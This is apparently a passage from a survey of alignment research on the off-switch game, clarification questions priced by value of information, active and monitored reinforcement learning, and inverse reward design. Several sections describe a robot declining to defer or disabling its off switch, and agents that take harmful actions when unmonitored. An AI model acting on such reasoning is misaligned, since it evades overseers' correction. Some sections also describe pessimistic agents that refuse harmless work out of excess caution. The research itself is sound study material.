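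| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would approve | Payoff if the human would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human approves exactly when U is at least zero. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is how much more it expects from waiting than from the better of its other two choices:

Δ = the smaller of P(U < 0) × E(−U | U < 0) and P(U > 0) × E(U | U > 0).

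The first term is the harm the robot avoids by not acting at once, and the second is the benefit it would give up by switching itself off. For the hotel they are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ is 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, when the human is rational, Δ is never negative and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. They compare this result to Good's theorem.

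In this version of the game, there is no penalty for waiting. We can add a penalty by keeping the hotel's possible values spread evenly over 100 points and shifting the whole range up or down. If the traveller would refuse with probability q ≤ 1/2, then Δ = 50q².

| Chance that she would refuse | Expected value of booking at once | Expected value of asking, before its cost | Most the assistant should pay to ask |
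|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 20% | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 45 | 45.125 | 0.125 |

Halving the chance of a refusal divides the value of asking by four, because refusals become rarer and the bookings she would refuse become less bad. If asking a question deducts 2 points, the assistant stops asking when it is more than 80% sure she would say yes.

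Suppose the assistant is 85% sure that she will welcome a booking. It then books without asking. 15% of such bookings are unwelcome, and each of those loses 7.5 points on average, so the expected loss is 1.125 points per booking. Asking a question would lose 2 points. But if she will stay at the same hotel on two trips, one question could prevent 2.25 points of expected loss, so the assistant should ask.

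Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, 2025) also add a penalty for communication. They prove that, with this penalty, a robot that is certain about the human's values never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They interpret this as the robot disabling its off switch, and conclude that people who value the switch should not penalise messages to the robot.

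That interpretation depends on treating "act without asking" and "disable the switch" as one move, as the game does. A real assistant could book the hotel without asking and still leave a working cancel button, which would take none of the traveller's attention unless she used it. Saving her attention is therefore a reason to skip the question, but not to remove the button.

### An agent that does not value learning

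Neth objects that AI agents might not be of the standard kind. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also refuse it. Neth points out that many people are cautious in these ways and may want their machines to be too. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, and a capable agent would know that its own updating might go wrong. Neth has shown elsewhere that an agent with any such doubt can sometimes rationally reject free information.

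However, the robot in the off-switch game doesn't have to update anything, because it proposes an action and the human decides whether it goes ahead. If the human is rational and waiting has no cost, waiting gives U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so it is at least as good as either alternative whatever U is. This reasoning applies to a cautious robot, or one without exact probabilities, as well as to a standard one.

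The objection has more force if the robot hears the human's view and then decides for itself, since the robot has to trust its own later judgement. Extensions of Good's theorem help here. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to agents whose evidence is uncertain. Skyrms shows that the details of the updating hardly matter so long as the agent trusts the result. For example, its current probability that the traveller wants the hotel, given that it will later be 70% sure she does, must be 70%. An agent that updates only approximately can meet this condition if it expects its approximations to be well calibrated. Neth's objection still applies to an agent that expects them to be biased, because that agent can't meet the condition.

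### Answers that may be wrong

Neth's other objection is that the human's answer may not reflect what she wants. The assistant may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Suppose the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 points, booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is accurate. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking if ε is more than about 1.2%.

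In this case, an assistant that learns from her answer acts differently from one that defers to it. With an error rate of 2%, a refusal is still more likely to be sincere than mistaken, but the assistant that learns would book anyway, because the hotels she would like gain her so much more than the others lose her. Hearing her answer and then deciding is therefore worth 40 points, the same as not asking, while obeying her is worth only 39.7. If asking takes away any points at all, the assistant won't ask.

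Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error, but in a less damaging form. Their imperfect human approves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), so she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If β is 2, she wrongly refuses a hotel worth 1 point 38% of the time, but one worth 10 points only 0.7% of the time. Over the range from −10 to 90, she is wrong about 2.8% of the time, more than twice Neth's limit. But her mistakes lower the average value of asking by only 0.06 points, to 40.44, so the assistant should still ask.

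This reply works for errors of judgement but not for errors caused by a bad microphone, which garbles important answers as often as trivial ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also accept that a robot should sometimes not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

A robot also tolerates more human error when it thinks its own mistake could be serious. Suppose the 10% of cases in which the human would object were worth −200 points on average instead of −5. The robot should then ask unless the human's answers are wrong more than 33% of the time. But it has to know that the harm could be that large. Neth argues that deference therefore depends on the robot's prior, which may be as hard to get right as the reward function it was meant to replace. A badly informed robot might not defer in the off-switch game, even though a well-informed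 one has good reason to.

Differences in information can also stop a robot from deferring to a human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the robot and the human different views of the situation, and the robot may do better by not deferring, even when the human is perfectly rational. Giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less often.

### Assistants that price their questions

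Developers now apply this rule to assistants built on language models. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model values each question by estimating how likely each answer is and how much better it could act after receiving that answer. It asks the question whose value most exceeds a fixed cost, and stops when no question's value exceeds that cost.

A more common method is to ask questions until the model reaches a set confidence, such as 90%, but this does not account for what is at stake. One test by Dong and colleagues mixes guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. A question that would raise the chance of a correct guess from 70% to 80% adds an average of 0.1 points for the animal and 1 point for the disease. If asking deducts half a point, the model should ask only about the disease. Across four kinds of task, weighing each question's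 expected gain against its deduction matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

*PACT* (2026) includes a simpler rule for robots that work with people. The robot estimates the probability that it needs to ask, and asks if that probability is greater than the penalty for interrupting divided by the penalty for an error. If an error is five times as bad as an interruption, the threshold is 20%.

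Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also take into account what the assistant can learn by acting. If a user can easily correct a wrong answer, asking beforehand may add nothing. When planning household tasks for simulated users, their assistant satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as they spent more effort on reasoning, so the extra effort did not make them better at noticing what they needed to ask.

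Both of these methods for language models look only one question ahead. This can fail when a single answer would not change the decision but several together would. Researchers had already encountered this problem in work on agents that repeatedly pay to learn what is wanted.

### Serving an option without seeing its reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies agents that learn by trial and error but see a reward only if they pay a query cost. Unseen rewards still count towards the agent's total. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. After 200 patients the difference between the treatments looks tiny, and at some point another evaluation is no longer worth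 the money.

Suppose a canteen's software chooses between two lunches each day. Diners are known to value the soup at 6 points, and the software assigns equal probability to a new curry being worth 4 or 10. It can serve the curry without learning its value, or pay for a survey that reveals it.

The curry is worth 7 points on average, so the software serves it even without a survey. Unlike Alice with her fruit, the canteen can serve the curry without giving anything up, though it doesn't learn anything by doing so.

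If the survey shows that the curry is worth 4, the canteen goes back to soup and gains 2 points at every later lunch. The chance of this is one half, so the survey adds an average of 1 point for each remaining lunch. Running the survey uses up 5 points, so it is worthwhile if more than five lunches remain.

If the curry were equally likely to be worth 2 or 8, serving it instead of the soup would lose the canteen 1 point on average. Serving it without a survey would be pointless because the canteen would learn nothing. With a survey, the canteen would gain on average only if more than six lunches followed.

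Now suppose the canteen has five counters, each with a familiar dish worth 6 points and a new dish worth 7 on average. The software is more uncertain about some new dishes than others. The new dishes' possible values are 5 or 9, 4 or 10, 3 or 11, 2 or 12, and 1 or 13. The table shows how many of the five new dishes the software should pay to have rated.

| Cost of a survey | 3 later lunches | 6 later lunches | 12 later lunches |
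|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The canteen leaves more dishes unrated as surveys become more expensive or fewer lunches remain. The first dishes it leaves unrated are those whose possible values are closest together, because it would lose least by being wrong about them. It still serves every unrated dish, so in this example an option can be tried without its value being learned.

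When rewards vary from one trial to the next, a single query may not be enough. Krueger and colleagues point out that in a bandit problem the best plan is to query for some number of rounds and then never again. The agent learns nothing new once it stops querying, and an answer is worth less as fewer rounds remain, as it is for Alice in a finite life.

### Why the value of a query is hard to calculate

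Deciding when to stop is difficult because an agent may need several observations before it changes its mind. Suppose a clinic has an old treatment that works for 50% of patients and a new one that works for either 80% or 40%. The clinic gives the higher figure a one in eight chance, so it expects the new treatment to work for 45% of patients.

If the clinic pays to observe one patient on the new treatment and the treatment works, that estimate rises to 48.9%, still below 50%. One observation therefore can't change the clinic's choice, so it seems to be worth nothing. Two successes would raise the estimate to 54.5%, and the clinic would switch.

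Suppose the clinic plans to observe a second patient only if the treatment works for the first. This adds an average of 0.01 successful treatments per later patient. If each evaluation counts as a loss of half a successful treatment, the gains make up for the losses after 78 later patients. With 1,000 patients to come, the plan is clearly worthwhile, but a clinic that considers only one observation at a time never starts observing.

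The agent therefore has to evaluate whole sequences of queries, and there are far too many to check. Krueger and colleagues note that if rewards are 0 or 1, the number of situations to consider grows roughly as n^(2K) for K options and n rounds. With two options and 100 rounds that is about 100 million, and with six options and 10,000 rounds it is about 10⁴⁸. The agent can't score each option separately, as the Gittins index does in ordinary bandit problems, because the choice between two options can depend on a third.

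Query costs also raise the unavoidable losses. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent loses little while comparing two nearly equal options, but here each observation adds the full query cost to its loss. In the worst case, its total loss over n rounds grows as n^(2/3) instead of √n. For a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

Common exploration methods fail completely here. An optimistic agent acts as if each uncertain option were as good as it plausibly could be. Thompson sampling picks one possible world at random according to the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were real. Both methods temporarily treat the rewards as known, so the agent has no reason to give up reward to observe them. An agent that learns which actions yield the most reward learns not to query, because adding a query to an action always lowers its net reward.

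### Rules of thumb

The "mind-changing cost heuristic" of Krueger and colleagues estimates how many consecutive queries it would take to make the second-best option look as good as the best. It multiplies that number by the query cost and compares the result with the loss the agent expects from committing permanently to its current favourite. Suppose the agent needs about eight queries at 2 points each, or 16 points, and expects to lose 0.02 points per round by committing. With 1,000 rounds left, the expected loss is 20 points, so it should query. With 700 rounds left, the expected loss is only 14 points, so it stops.

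In tests with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, this heuristic never quite beat the best competing method, but it was less sensitive to the cost. Some competing methods did not account for the cost and sometimes performed badly as a result.

Krueger and colleagues also tested agents whose actions lead from one situation to another. Such an agent need not query the reward of a step it has to take anyway. One of their rules sets the number of queries for each action in proportion to the value of knowing its reward and the number of episodes left, divided by the query cost. The rule did well in a maze with many unavoidable steps, but in a simple chain of ten states it queried too much and did worse than rules that simulated different query plans. When the query cost was high, an agent that never queried did very well in the chain, partly because its optimistic prior happened to suit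 that task.

### Searching through imagined futures

Schulze and Evans have the agent simulate its future. It repeatedly draws a possible world from its beliefs and plays out a series of actions in it, with and without queries. It records the average total for each branch of the resulting tree and explores promising branches more often.

An existing method of this kind, BAMCP, almost never queried. Once a simulation went beyond the branches already explored, BAMCP chose actions without using what the simulated queries had revealed, so querying seemed to have only a downside. An improved version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated agent learn from its simulated queries and runs several simulations before judging a branch.

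They tested both versions on two options that gave 1 point with probabilities of 20% and 80%, with a query cost of 0.5 points. With more than about 15 rounds, BAMCP++ scored close to an agent that knew the better option from the start but was charged for three queries. With fewer rounds, it often failed to query when it should have. Given the agent's prior, seeing one success would raise its estimate of an option from 50% to 75%, while after a failure it could switch to the other option. One query therefore gains 0.125 points per later round on average, which makes up for the query cost after four rounds. Yet with 15 rounds, BAMCP++ still rated not querying as better after 100,000 simulations, because most of the simulated futures that began with a query did not use what it revealed.

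On 25 random problems with five states and three actions, BAMCP++ scored 60.2 on average. The rule "query each action the first N times" scored 55.7, and a version of the mind-changing heuristic scored 48.5. The simple rule scored higher on some larger problems. On the hardest, with ten states and 50 episodes, it scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ scored 32.9. The tree of possible futures was much larger there, but the number of simulations was the same. A longer horizon makes a query more valuable but also makes that value harder to estimate by search.

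These were tiny artificial worlds, but anyone who buys human comparisons to train a language model faces the same trade-off. Paying also always revealed the reward in these worlds. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) drops this assumption. If a payment reveals the reward only one time in four, the agent pays on average four times the query cost for each reward it sees. Some rewards stay hidden however much it pays.

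## Rewards that can never be observed

Suppose a household robot spills water while its owner is out, and no sensor covers that part of the floor. The robot can't find out how bad the spill was, no matter how much effort it makes, but the owner minds as much as if she had watched it happen. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) use a similar robot in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* to introduce a model of agents that always earn rewards but do not always see them.

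### How the monitor works

A Markov decision process is the usual model of an agent that learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a place in the house, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and action.

Parisi and colleagues add a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor has its own states, such as the owner being home or away, and its own actions, such as calling her. The agent observes a joint state (where it is and whether she is home) and takes a joint action (mop the floor and call her). It then sees either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means there was a reward that the agent did not observe. Using the monitor can also bring a reward, such as −0.2 for each call. The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted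 sum of both kinds of reward, including the ones it never sees.

Paying a fee to see a reward is a simple case of this model. In other cases the robot may first have to walk to a button, or its request may fail.

Work on this model usually assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning that any reward it shows is the real one. An owner who praises everything the robot does would violate this assumption. So would software that limits rewards to between −1 and 1, because it would show a fire worth −10 as −1, the same as a broken cup.

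Even with a truthful monitor, the agent needs a way to handle ⊥. If it counts ⊥ as zero, it can learn to take harmful actions when it isn't monitored. Suppose one errand earns 2 points on the way out and loses 10 on the way back, while another earns 1 and loses 1. The first loses 8 points overall and the second breaks even. But an agent that asks for monitoring only on the way out will conclude that the first errand gains 2 points and the second 1. In tests on a small grid, an agent that counted ⊥ as zero walked over cells with a penalty of −10, and asked for monitoring only when it was about to collect a reward.

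An agent that ignores every step where the reward is hidden (⊥) learns only while it is monitored, so it keeps asking for monitoring it no longer needs. A better method is to keep a separate estimate of each reward, update it only when the reward is visible, and use it when the reward is hidden. A robot that has learned from its owner that spills are bad will then also avoid them when she is out. With a truthful monitor and a finite number of states and actions, an agent can learn the best behaviour this way, provided it can see every reward at least some of the time.

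### Problems that look the same

If some rewards are never visible, the agent cannot tell its real problem from any other that has the same states, actions, monitor and visible rewards but different hidden rewards. All of these problems would give the agent exactly the same experience.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* defines a problem as solvable if it is the only one on its list, which means that the agent can eventually see every reward, and as unsolvable otherwise. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which a problem is solvable if a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best for every problem on its list.

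The two definitions differ when a hidden reward doesn't matter. If the robot already knows an option that gives the highest possible reward, no hidden option can be better, so it can act perfectly without knowing what the others are worth. The other extreme is a "hopeless" problem, in which every policy is best for some problem on the list. A robot that never sees any reward faces a hopeless problem.

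### Three doors

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives an example of what an agent can do about a hidden reward that matters. The agent repeatedly chooses among three doors. The right door leads to a snake and the middle door to gold. The left door leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. In the paper's experiments, the snake is worth −10 points, the gold 0.1 and the treasure 1.

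Many learning methods optimistically treat an uncertain option as better than the evidence so far suggests. The agent then tries the option, and either it is as good as hoped or the agent lowers its estimate. Suppose the agent assumes a door is worth 1 point until it sees that door's reward. Once it has seen the reward n times, it values the door at the average reward plus a bonus of 1/√n. After seeing the gold twice, it values the middle door at 0.1 + 0.71 = 0.81. It still values the left door at 1, so it opens that one. It doesn't see the reward, so its estimate stays at 1 and it keeps opening the left door forever. If there is a snake behind it, the agent loses 10 points each time without finding out.

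A pessimistic agent assumes that a reward it can't see is as low as any reward could be. It values the left door at −10 and takes the gold. More generally, it looks for a minimax-optimal policy, which is the policy with the best worst case:

the policy π that maximises [the lowest value of π in any problem on the list].

The worst case is the same for every policy and occurs when every hidden reward has the lowest possible value. The agent can therefore assign that value to every hidden reward and plan as usual.

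If the left door leads to the treasure, the pessimistic agent misses 0.9 points each time it chooses, and it never learns of its mistake. It may be reasonable to give up those points to avoid the snake. An agent that maximised its expected reward would open the left door only if it were at least 92% sure of finding treasure.

Pessimism is harder to justify if the worst thing behind the left door is an empty room worth 0. The left door would then have the higher expected reward whenever the chance of treasure was above 10%. The pessimistic agent would take the gold even if the chance were 99%, because its rule doesn't use probabilities. It would give up an average of 0.89 points per choice to avoid a possible loss of 0.1.

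### Rewards that are visible but easy to miss

Optimism can also fail when the agent could see every reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, and pushing it gives a negative reward. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are equally valuable, so it skips the button and takes the nearer coin. It doesn't see the coin's value, so it has no reason to act differently next time.

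They separate exploration from any estimate of reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each joint action in each joint state, and heads for the least-tried combination when (log t)/N is above a set threshold, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the count for that combination. With a threshold of 1, the agent explores after 1,000 steps if it has tried some combination fewer than 7 times, and after a million steps if fewer than 14. Exploration therefore never stops, but it takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

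The agent in the corridor will eventually push the button and find the large coin, because pushing the button is one of the combinations it has to try. In tests with several grids and monitors, this directed method was the only one of six that learned well with every monitor. Parisi and colleagues prove that it converges to the best policy if every reward is sometimes visible, but they don't show how long this takes.

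The directed method tries every combination about equally often, including ones that obviously don't matter. It also has no special treatment for a reward that never appears, so it keeps its initial estimate of that reward.

### Pessimism after enough attempts

Monitored MBIE-EB, the algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, uses optimistic estimates for rewards it has observed and pessimistic estimates for those it has not. It uses the pessimistic estimates only after making enough attempts to observe the reward.

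The algorithm keeps separate exploration bonuses for environment rewards, monitor rewards, and the way joint actions change the joint state. Each bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the relevant count. For an environment reward, that count includes only the times the agent saw the reward. If the robot has washed the dishes 100 times and the owner watched 4 of them, its bonus for that reward is proportional to 1/√4 (a half), not 1/√100 (a tenth). What the robot learned on those four occasions also applies when the owner is out, so it doesn't have to relearn the value of clean dishes for each state of the monitor.

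If the agent has never seen a reward, the algorithm replaces both the estimate and its bonus with the lowest possible reward. This keeps the agent from endlessly opening the left door, but could make it give up too soon. Suppose the monitor shows the reward behind a door only 5% of the time. After one failed attempt, the agent would value the door at −10 and might never try again, though it would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the reward at least once.

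The algorithm therefore devotes some episodes entirely to seeing new rewards. In these episodes a second learner ignores what the outcomes are worth and earns points for revealing rewards that the agent has never seen. It is optimistic about its chances. After n failed attempts, it assumes that the probability of seeing the reward on the next attempt is

1 − e^(−c/n),

where c sets how cautious it is about giving up. If c is 3, this is the highest probability at which n failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. It is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The second learner thus loses interest in the left door gradually, as the evidence grows that nobody can see what is behind it.

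In the experiments, the number of episodes the agent spends trying to observe rewards grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With the settings used there, these attempts take up nearly all of the first 1,460 episodes, but only about 18% of the first 10,000 and 2% of the first 100,000. Each visit to a hidden snake loses 10 points, whether or not the agent sees the loss. If the snake could destroy the robot, even a single attempt might be too dangerous.

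In experiments with parts of the algorithm removed, the version without pessimism did as well as the full version when every reward was visible. When some rewards were hidden, it kept returning to them. The version with pessimism but no second learner did well when the monitor was reliable, because one attempt was enough to show whether a reward was visible. It failed when the monitor worked only 5% of the time.

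### What the algorithm guarantees, and how fast it learns

The algorithm comes with a proof that, with high probability, its policy is within ε of the best worst-case value at all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that number is at most

(states × actions × episode length) / (ε³ × (1 − δ)⁵ × ρ),

where δ is the discount factor and ρ is the lowest probability, above zero, with which any reward is visible. This form applies when 1/ρ is larger than the number of states. Otherwise the number of states takes the place of 1/ρ.

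Halving the chance of seeing a rare reward therefore doubles the bound. No algorithm can avoid this kind of dependence, because an agent that sees one reward in twenty needs about twenty times as many attempts to collect the same evidence. The bound is far too loose to predict how long learning takes in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 0.1, the terms 1/ε³ and 1/(1 − δ)⁵ alone multiply it by 10¹³.

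In practice the algorithm is much faster. It clearly beat the directed method on 43 of 48 small benchmark tasks from the earlier work and did about equally well on the other 5. Every reward in these tasks was visible at least some of the time, so the results show more efficient exploration but don't test the algorithm's pessimism.

In a task called Bottleneck, the agent has to reach a treasure worth 1 while avoiding a snake worth −10 and several cells whose rewards are also −10 but never visible. It sees the other rewards only while a monitor is on, and it receives an extra −0.2 at every step the monitor is on. It has to go to a button to switch the monitor on or off. Over 30 runs, the new algorithm learned the minimax-optimal route, even when the monitor showed a reward only 5% of the time. When the agent knew in advance how this unreliable monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps.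 The directed method kept visiting the cells whose rewards were never visible.

That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the directed method started with random estimates between −0.1 and 0.1 and could not correct them for the hidden cells. If it starts with estimates of −10 instead, it also converges to the minimax-optimal policy. In further tests with this change, the new algorithm still learned faster, especially when the monitor had many states. Both methods were now pessimistic, so the new algorithm's advantage came from better exploration.

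The rewards in Bottleneck's hidden cells were also exactly as low as the algorithm assumed. If those rewards had been high, the algorithm would have learned the same route, which might have been worse than one through the hidden cells. The test therefore shows that the algorithm finds the policy it is meant to find, but not that this policy is good when hidden rewards are often high.

### If the lowest reward is wrong

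The algorithm doesn't learn the lowest possible reward from experience. Someone has to supply it, and the algorithm's guarantee depends on how accurate that number is.

Suppose the treasure lies beyond one hidden cell, while the gold is freely accessible. If the agent believes that the hidden reward could be as low as −10, it takes the gold, because fetching the treasure could leave it with 1 − 10 = −9 points. Now suppose the cell's reward is −10, but the designer tells the agent that no reward is below −0.5. The agent then expects at least 0.5 points from fetching the treasure and crosses the cell in every episode, losing 9 points each time. It cannot discover the mistake because it observes only the treasure's reward and not the cell's.

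Such errors can also build up over time. If the agent crosses a hidden cell at every step and each gives a reward 0.1 points below the assumed minimum, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the true discounted total can be 10 points below the guaranteed one.

If the supposed minimum is too low, the guarantee still holds, but the agent becomes too cautious. Suppose no reward is below −0.5 but the designer enters −10 to be safe. The agent then takes the gold and gets 0.1 points instead of at least 0.5 from the treasure. It would also avoid a single hidden cell by taking almost any detour that lost it less than 10 points. A household robot with this setting might refuse to enter any room without a sensor.

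If every route crosses hidden cells, the agent prefers the route with the fewest, whatever those cells contain. If it cannot observe any rewards, it may end each episode as soon as it can, because it treats every further step as the worst possible outcome.

Choosing the minimum requires some idea of how bad an outcome could be when nobody has been able to observe it. Neth's objection about the robot's prior in the off-switch game applies here too, since the agent's caution depends on this minimum, which may be as hard to get right as the missing reward.

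### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

The results above treat each reward as a separate fact, so seeing one reveals nothing about another. But people would assume that a houseplant in a room without a sensor needs water because other houseplants do.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling test whether an agent can do the same. Their simulated robot looks after eight plants in a room of 100 squares. It gets 1 point for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. This room has more than 10²¹ possible states, too many to keep in a table, so the robot uses a neural network to estimate rewards from what it sees around it.

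In one experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room, but it learned to water plants properly in both halves. The network's estimates were practically as good in the right half, where its average squared error was 1.004 times its error in the left. This problem is formally unsolvable, because watering could in principle be harmful on the right. The robot succeeded because both halves followed the same rule, which its observations could not have confirmed.

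The next experiment added four cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus was worth −1, but the robot never saw that penalty. Although the cacti looked different from the plants, the robot watered them about as often. The ratio of the error in the right half to the error in the left half was now over two billion, partly because the network made almost no error in the left half. Good performance on visible rewards therefore did not reveal the problem.

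To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 networks on the same visible rewards from different random starting points. Such networks tend to make similar predictions about familiar things and different predictions about unfamiliar ones. The robot repeatedly drew ten of them at random and improved its policy using whichever one scored that policy lowest. This is less pessimistic than assuming the worst possible reward, because the robot can still water an unseen plant if even the most pessimistic of the ten networks predicts that it will be worthwhile.

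In this test the robot could see the rewards for both plants and cacti in the left half, and the right half also contained new kinds of plant. A robot with a single network watered one new kind about 4.0 times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants on the left (3.3 times). The cautious robot watered that kind about 0.8 times per episode and watered the ordinary plants somewhat more than before.

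Mohammedalamen and Bowling count the reduction as a success, but the robot had no evidence about whether the new plants needed water. If they did, its caution would leave them dry, just as the pessimistic agent leaves the treasure behind the left door. Every version of the robot left two other new kinds of plant unwatered. The method only adds caution, so it could not have led the robot to water them.

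## Outcomes too dangerous to try

A robot that drives into lava is destroyed before it can use what it learns about how bad lava is. It therefore has to learn the value of such outcomes without trying them. The obvious source is the person who writes its reward function, but she may not have thought of lava either.

### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) models this problem in a small simulated world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which her function does not penalise. If it optimises the function as written, it may drive straight through the lava.

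Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should treat her function, which they call the proxy, as evidence of what she wants. The value of a route is the amount of each terrain on it times that terrain's weight, added up. The robot wants to know the true weights, w. Its belief after seeing the proxy is proportional to

P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the robot's prior. φ lists how much of each terrain the robot would cross on the training maps if it followed the proxy, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true weights. A higher β means a more skilled designer. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, so the robot compares her choice with the alternatives.

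Suppose each step on dirt loses 1 point, and the robot assigns equal probability to a step on grass losing 3 points or 1. The designer can write either a proxy that leads to a route with 8 steps on dirt, or one that leads to a shortcut with 2 steps on dirt and 4 on grass. She writes the first. If grass loses 3 points, the routes are worth −8 and −14, and with β at 1 she would choose the first proxy 99.8% of the time. If grass loses 1 point, they are worth −8 and −6, and she would choose the first only 12% of the time. Given her choice, the robot now assigns 89% probability to grass losing 3 points.

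Neither route crosses lava, so neither route's value depends on whether a step on lava loses 100 points or gains 100. The designer would have made the same choice in either case, so her proxy gives the robot no evidence about lava. Unless the robot's prior links lava to dirt or grass, it remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, even if the proxy gives lava a weight of zero.

### Planning for a bad surprise

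A robot that is unsure about lava may still walk into it. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a step on lava being worth −10, −1 or +8 points. The average is −1, the same as dirt, so a robot that maximises expected reward will treat lava like dirt.

The risk-averse robot in Lavaland chooses the route with the best worst case, like the pessimistic agent that faced hidden rewards. It uses the worst values in a sample of weights drawn from its beliefs, rather than a fixed minimum. A step on lava now counts as −10. A route with 5 steps on dirt and 1 on lava has a worst case of −15, so the robot prefers any dirt route of up to 14 steps.

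A planner can take the worst case over a whole route or separately at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step method more reliable, probably because the sample then needs only one set of weights in which lava is bad. With the whole-route method, a single set of weights would have to contain the worst case for every terrain at once.

The robot also needs a reference point for reward. If standing still counts as zero under every set of weights, the robot will move only if moving is better than standing still under all of them. The best results came from assigning zero to the average mix of terrain in training, so that an unsure robot falls back on the kind of route it would have taken in training.

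### Four tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often a robot entered lava on test maps that were 5% lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava.

In the first test, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, and the risk-averse robot avoided the lava. In the second, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took its reward literally could treat lava as its goal. The training data left unclear which sensor the designer cared about, so the risk-averse robot tended to head for a target that both sensors recognised, and it entered lava less often than the literal robot.

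The other two tests are more realistic, because a designer who has forgotten about lava is unlikely to build a lava detector. In both, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell of the map, and their distribution depended on the terrain. In the third test, the designer fitted her reward function directly to these numbers, using examples of dirt, grass and the target. The risk-averse robot again mostly stayed out of the lava.

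In the fourth test, software first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. Every method did much worse. The software had no label for lava, so it had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target. The robot could then hardly be cautious about that cell, because the label was a familiar one.

### Avoiding the gold as well

Caution looks good in Lavaland because the unfamiliar terrain there is always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, much as the pessimistic agent left the treasure behind its door. They expect the robot will have to go back and ask the designer.

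*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) simulates a robot that keeps asking its designer about the reward function while it is in use. An earlier method asked the designer to compare candidate reward functions on a single training map. After about 50 questions it came close to the best performance, but it did not quite find the true reward function, because her answers about one map do not reveal everything she cares about. The newer robot stores the maps it meets in use. Once it has a batch, it shows the designer several candidate functions and asks which one leads to the best behaviour on each map.

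The robot needed 10 to 30 of her choices, one per map, to find the true reward function, depending on the size and number of batches. It needed about 40 when every new batch contained features absent from earlier batches.

That figure may be too optimistic. The experiment had six batches of ten answers each, so the robot was already performing optimally before the last two batches introduced new features. It chose from a set of candidate reward functions that included the true one, and the answers about earlier features had probably been enough to identify it. A designer who has never thought of lava can't be sure that her candidates include the right penalty for it.

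The robot was also risk-averse while it waited for answers, which matters because it asked about a new terrain only after encountering it. When it was very unsure, the variance of its reward was little more than half that of a robot that ignored risk. But it sometimes stayed near its starting point instead of going to its goal, a problem that Liampas calls "blindness to success".

A program with access to the true reward function gave all the answers. A real designer would have to work out what each candidate would make the robot do, so she would answer more slowly and sometimes wrongly.

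### The trap in thorough exploration

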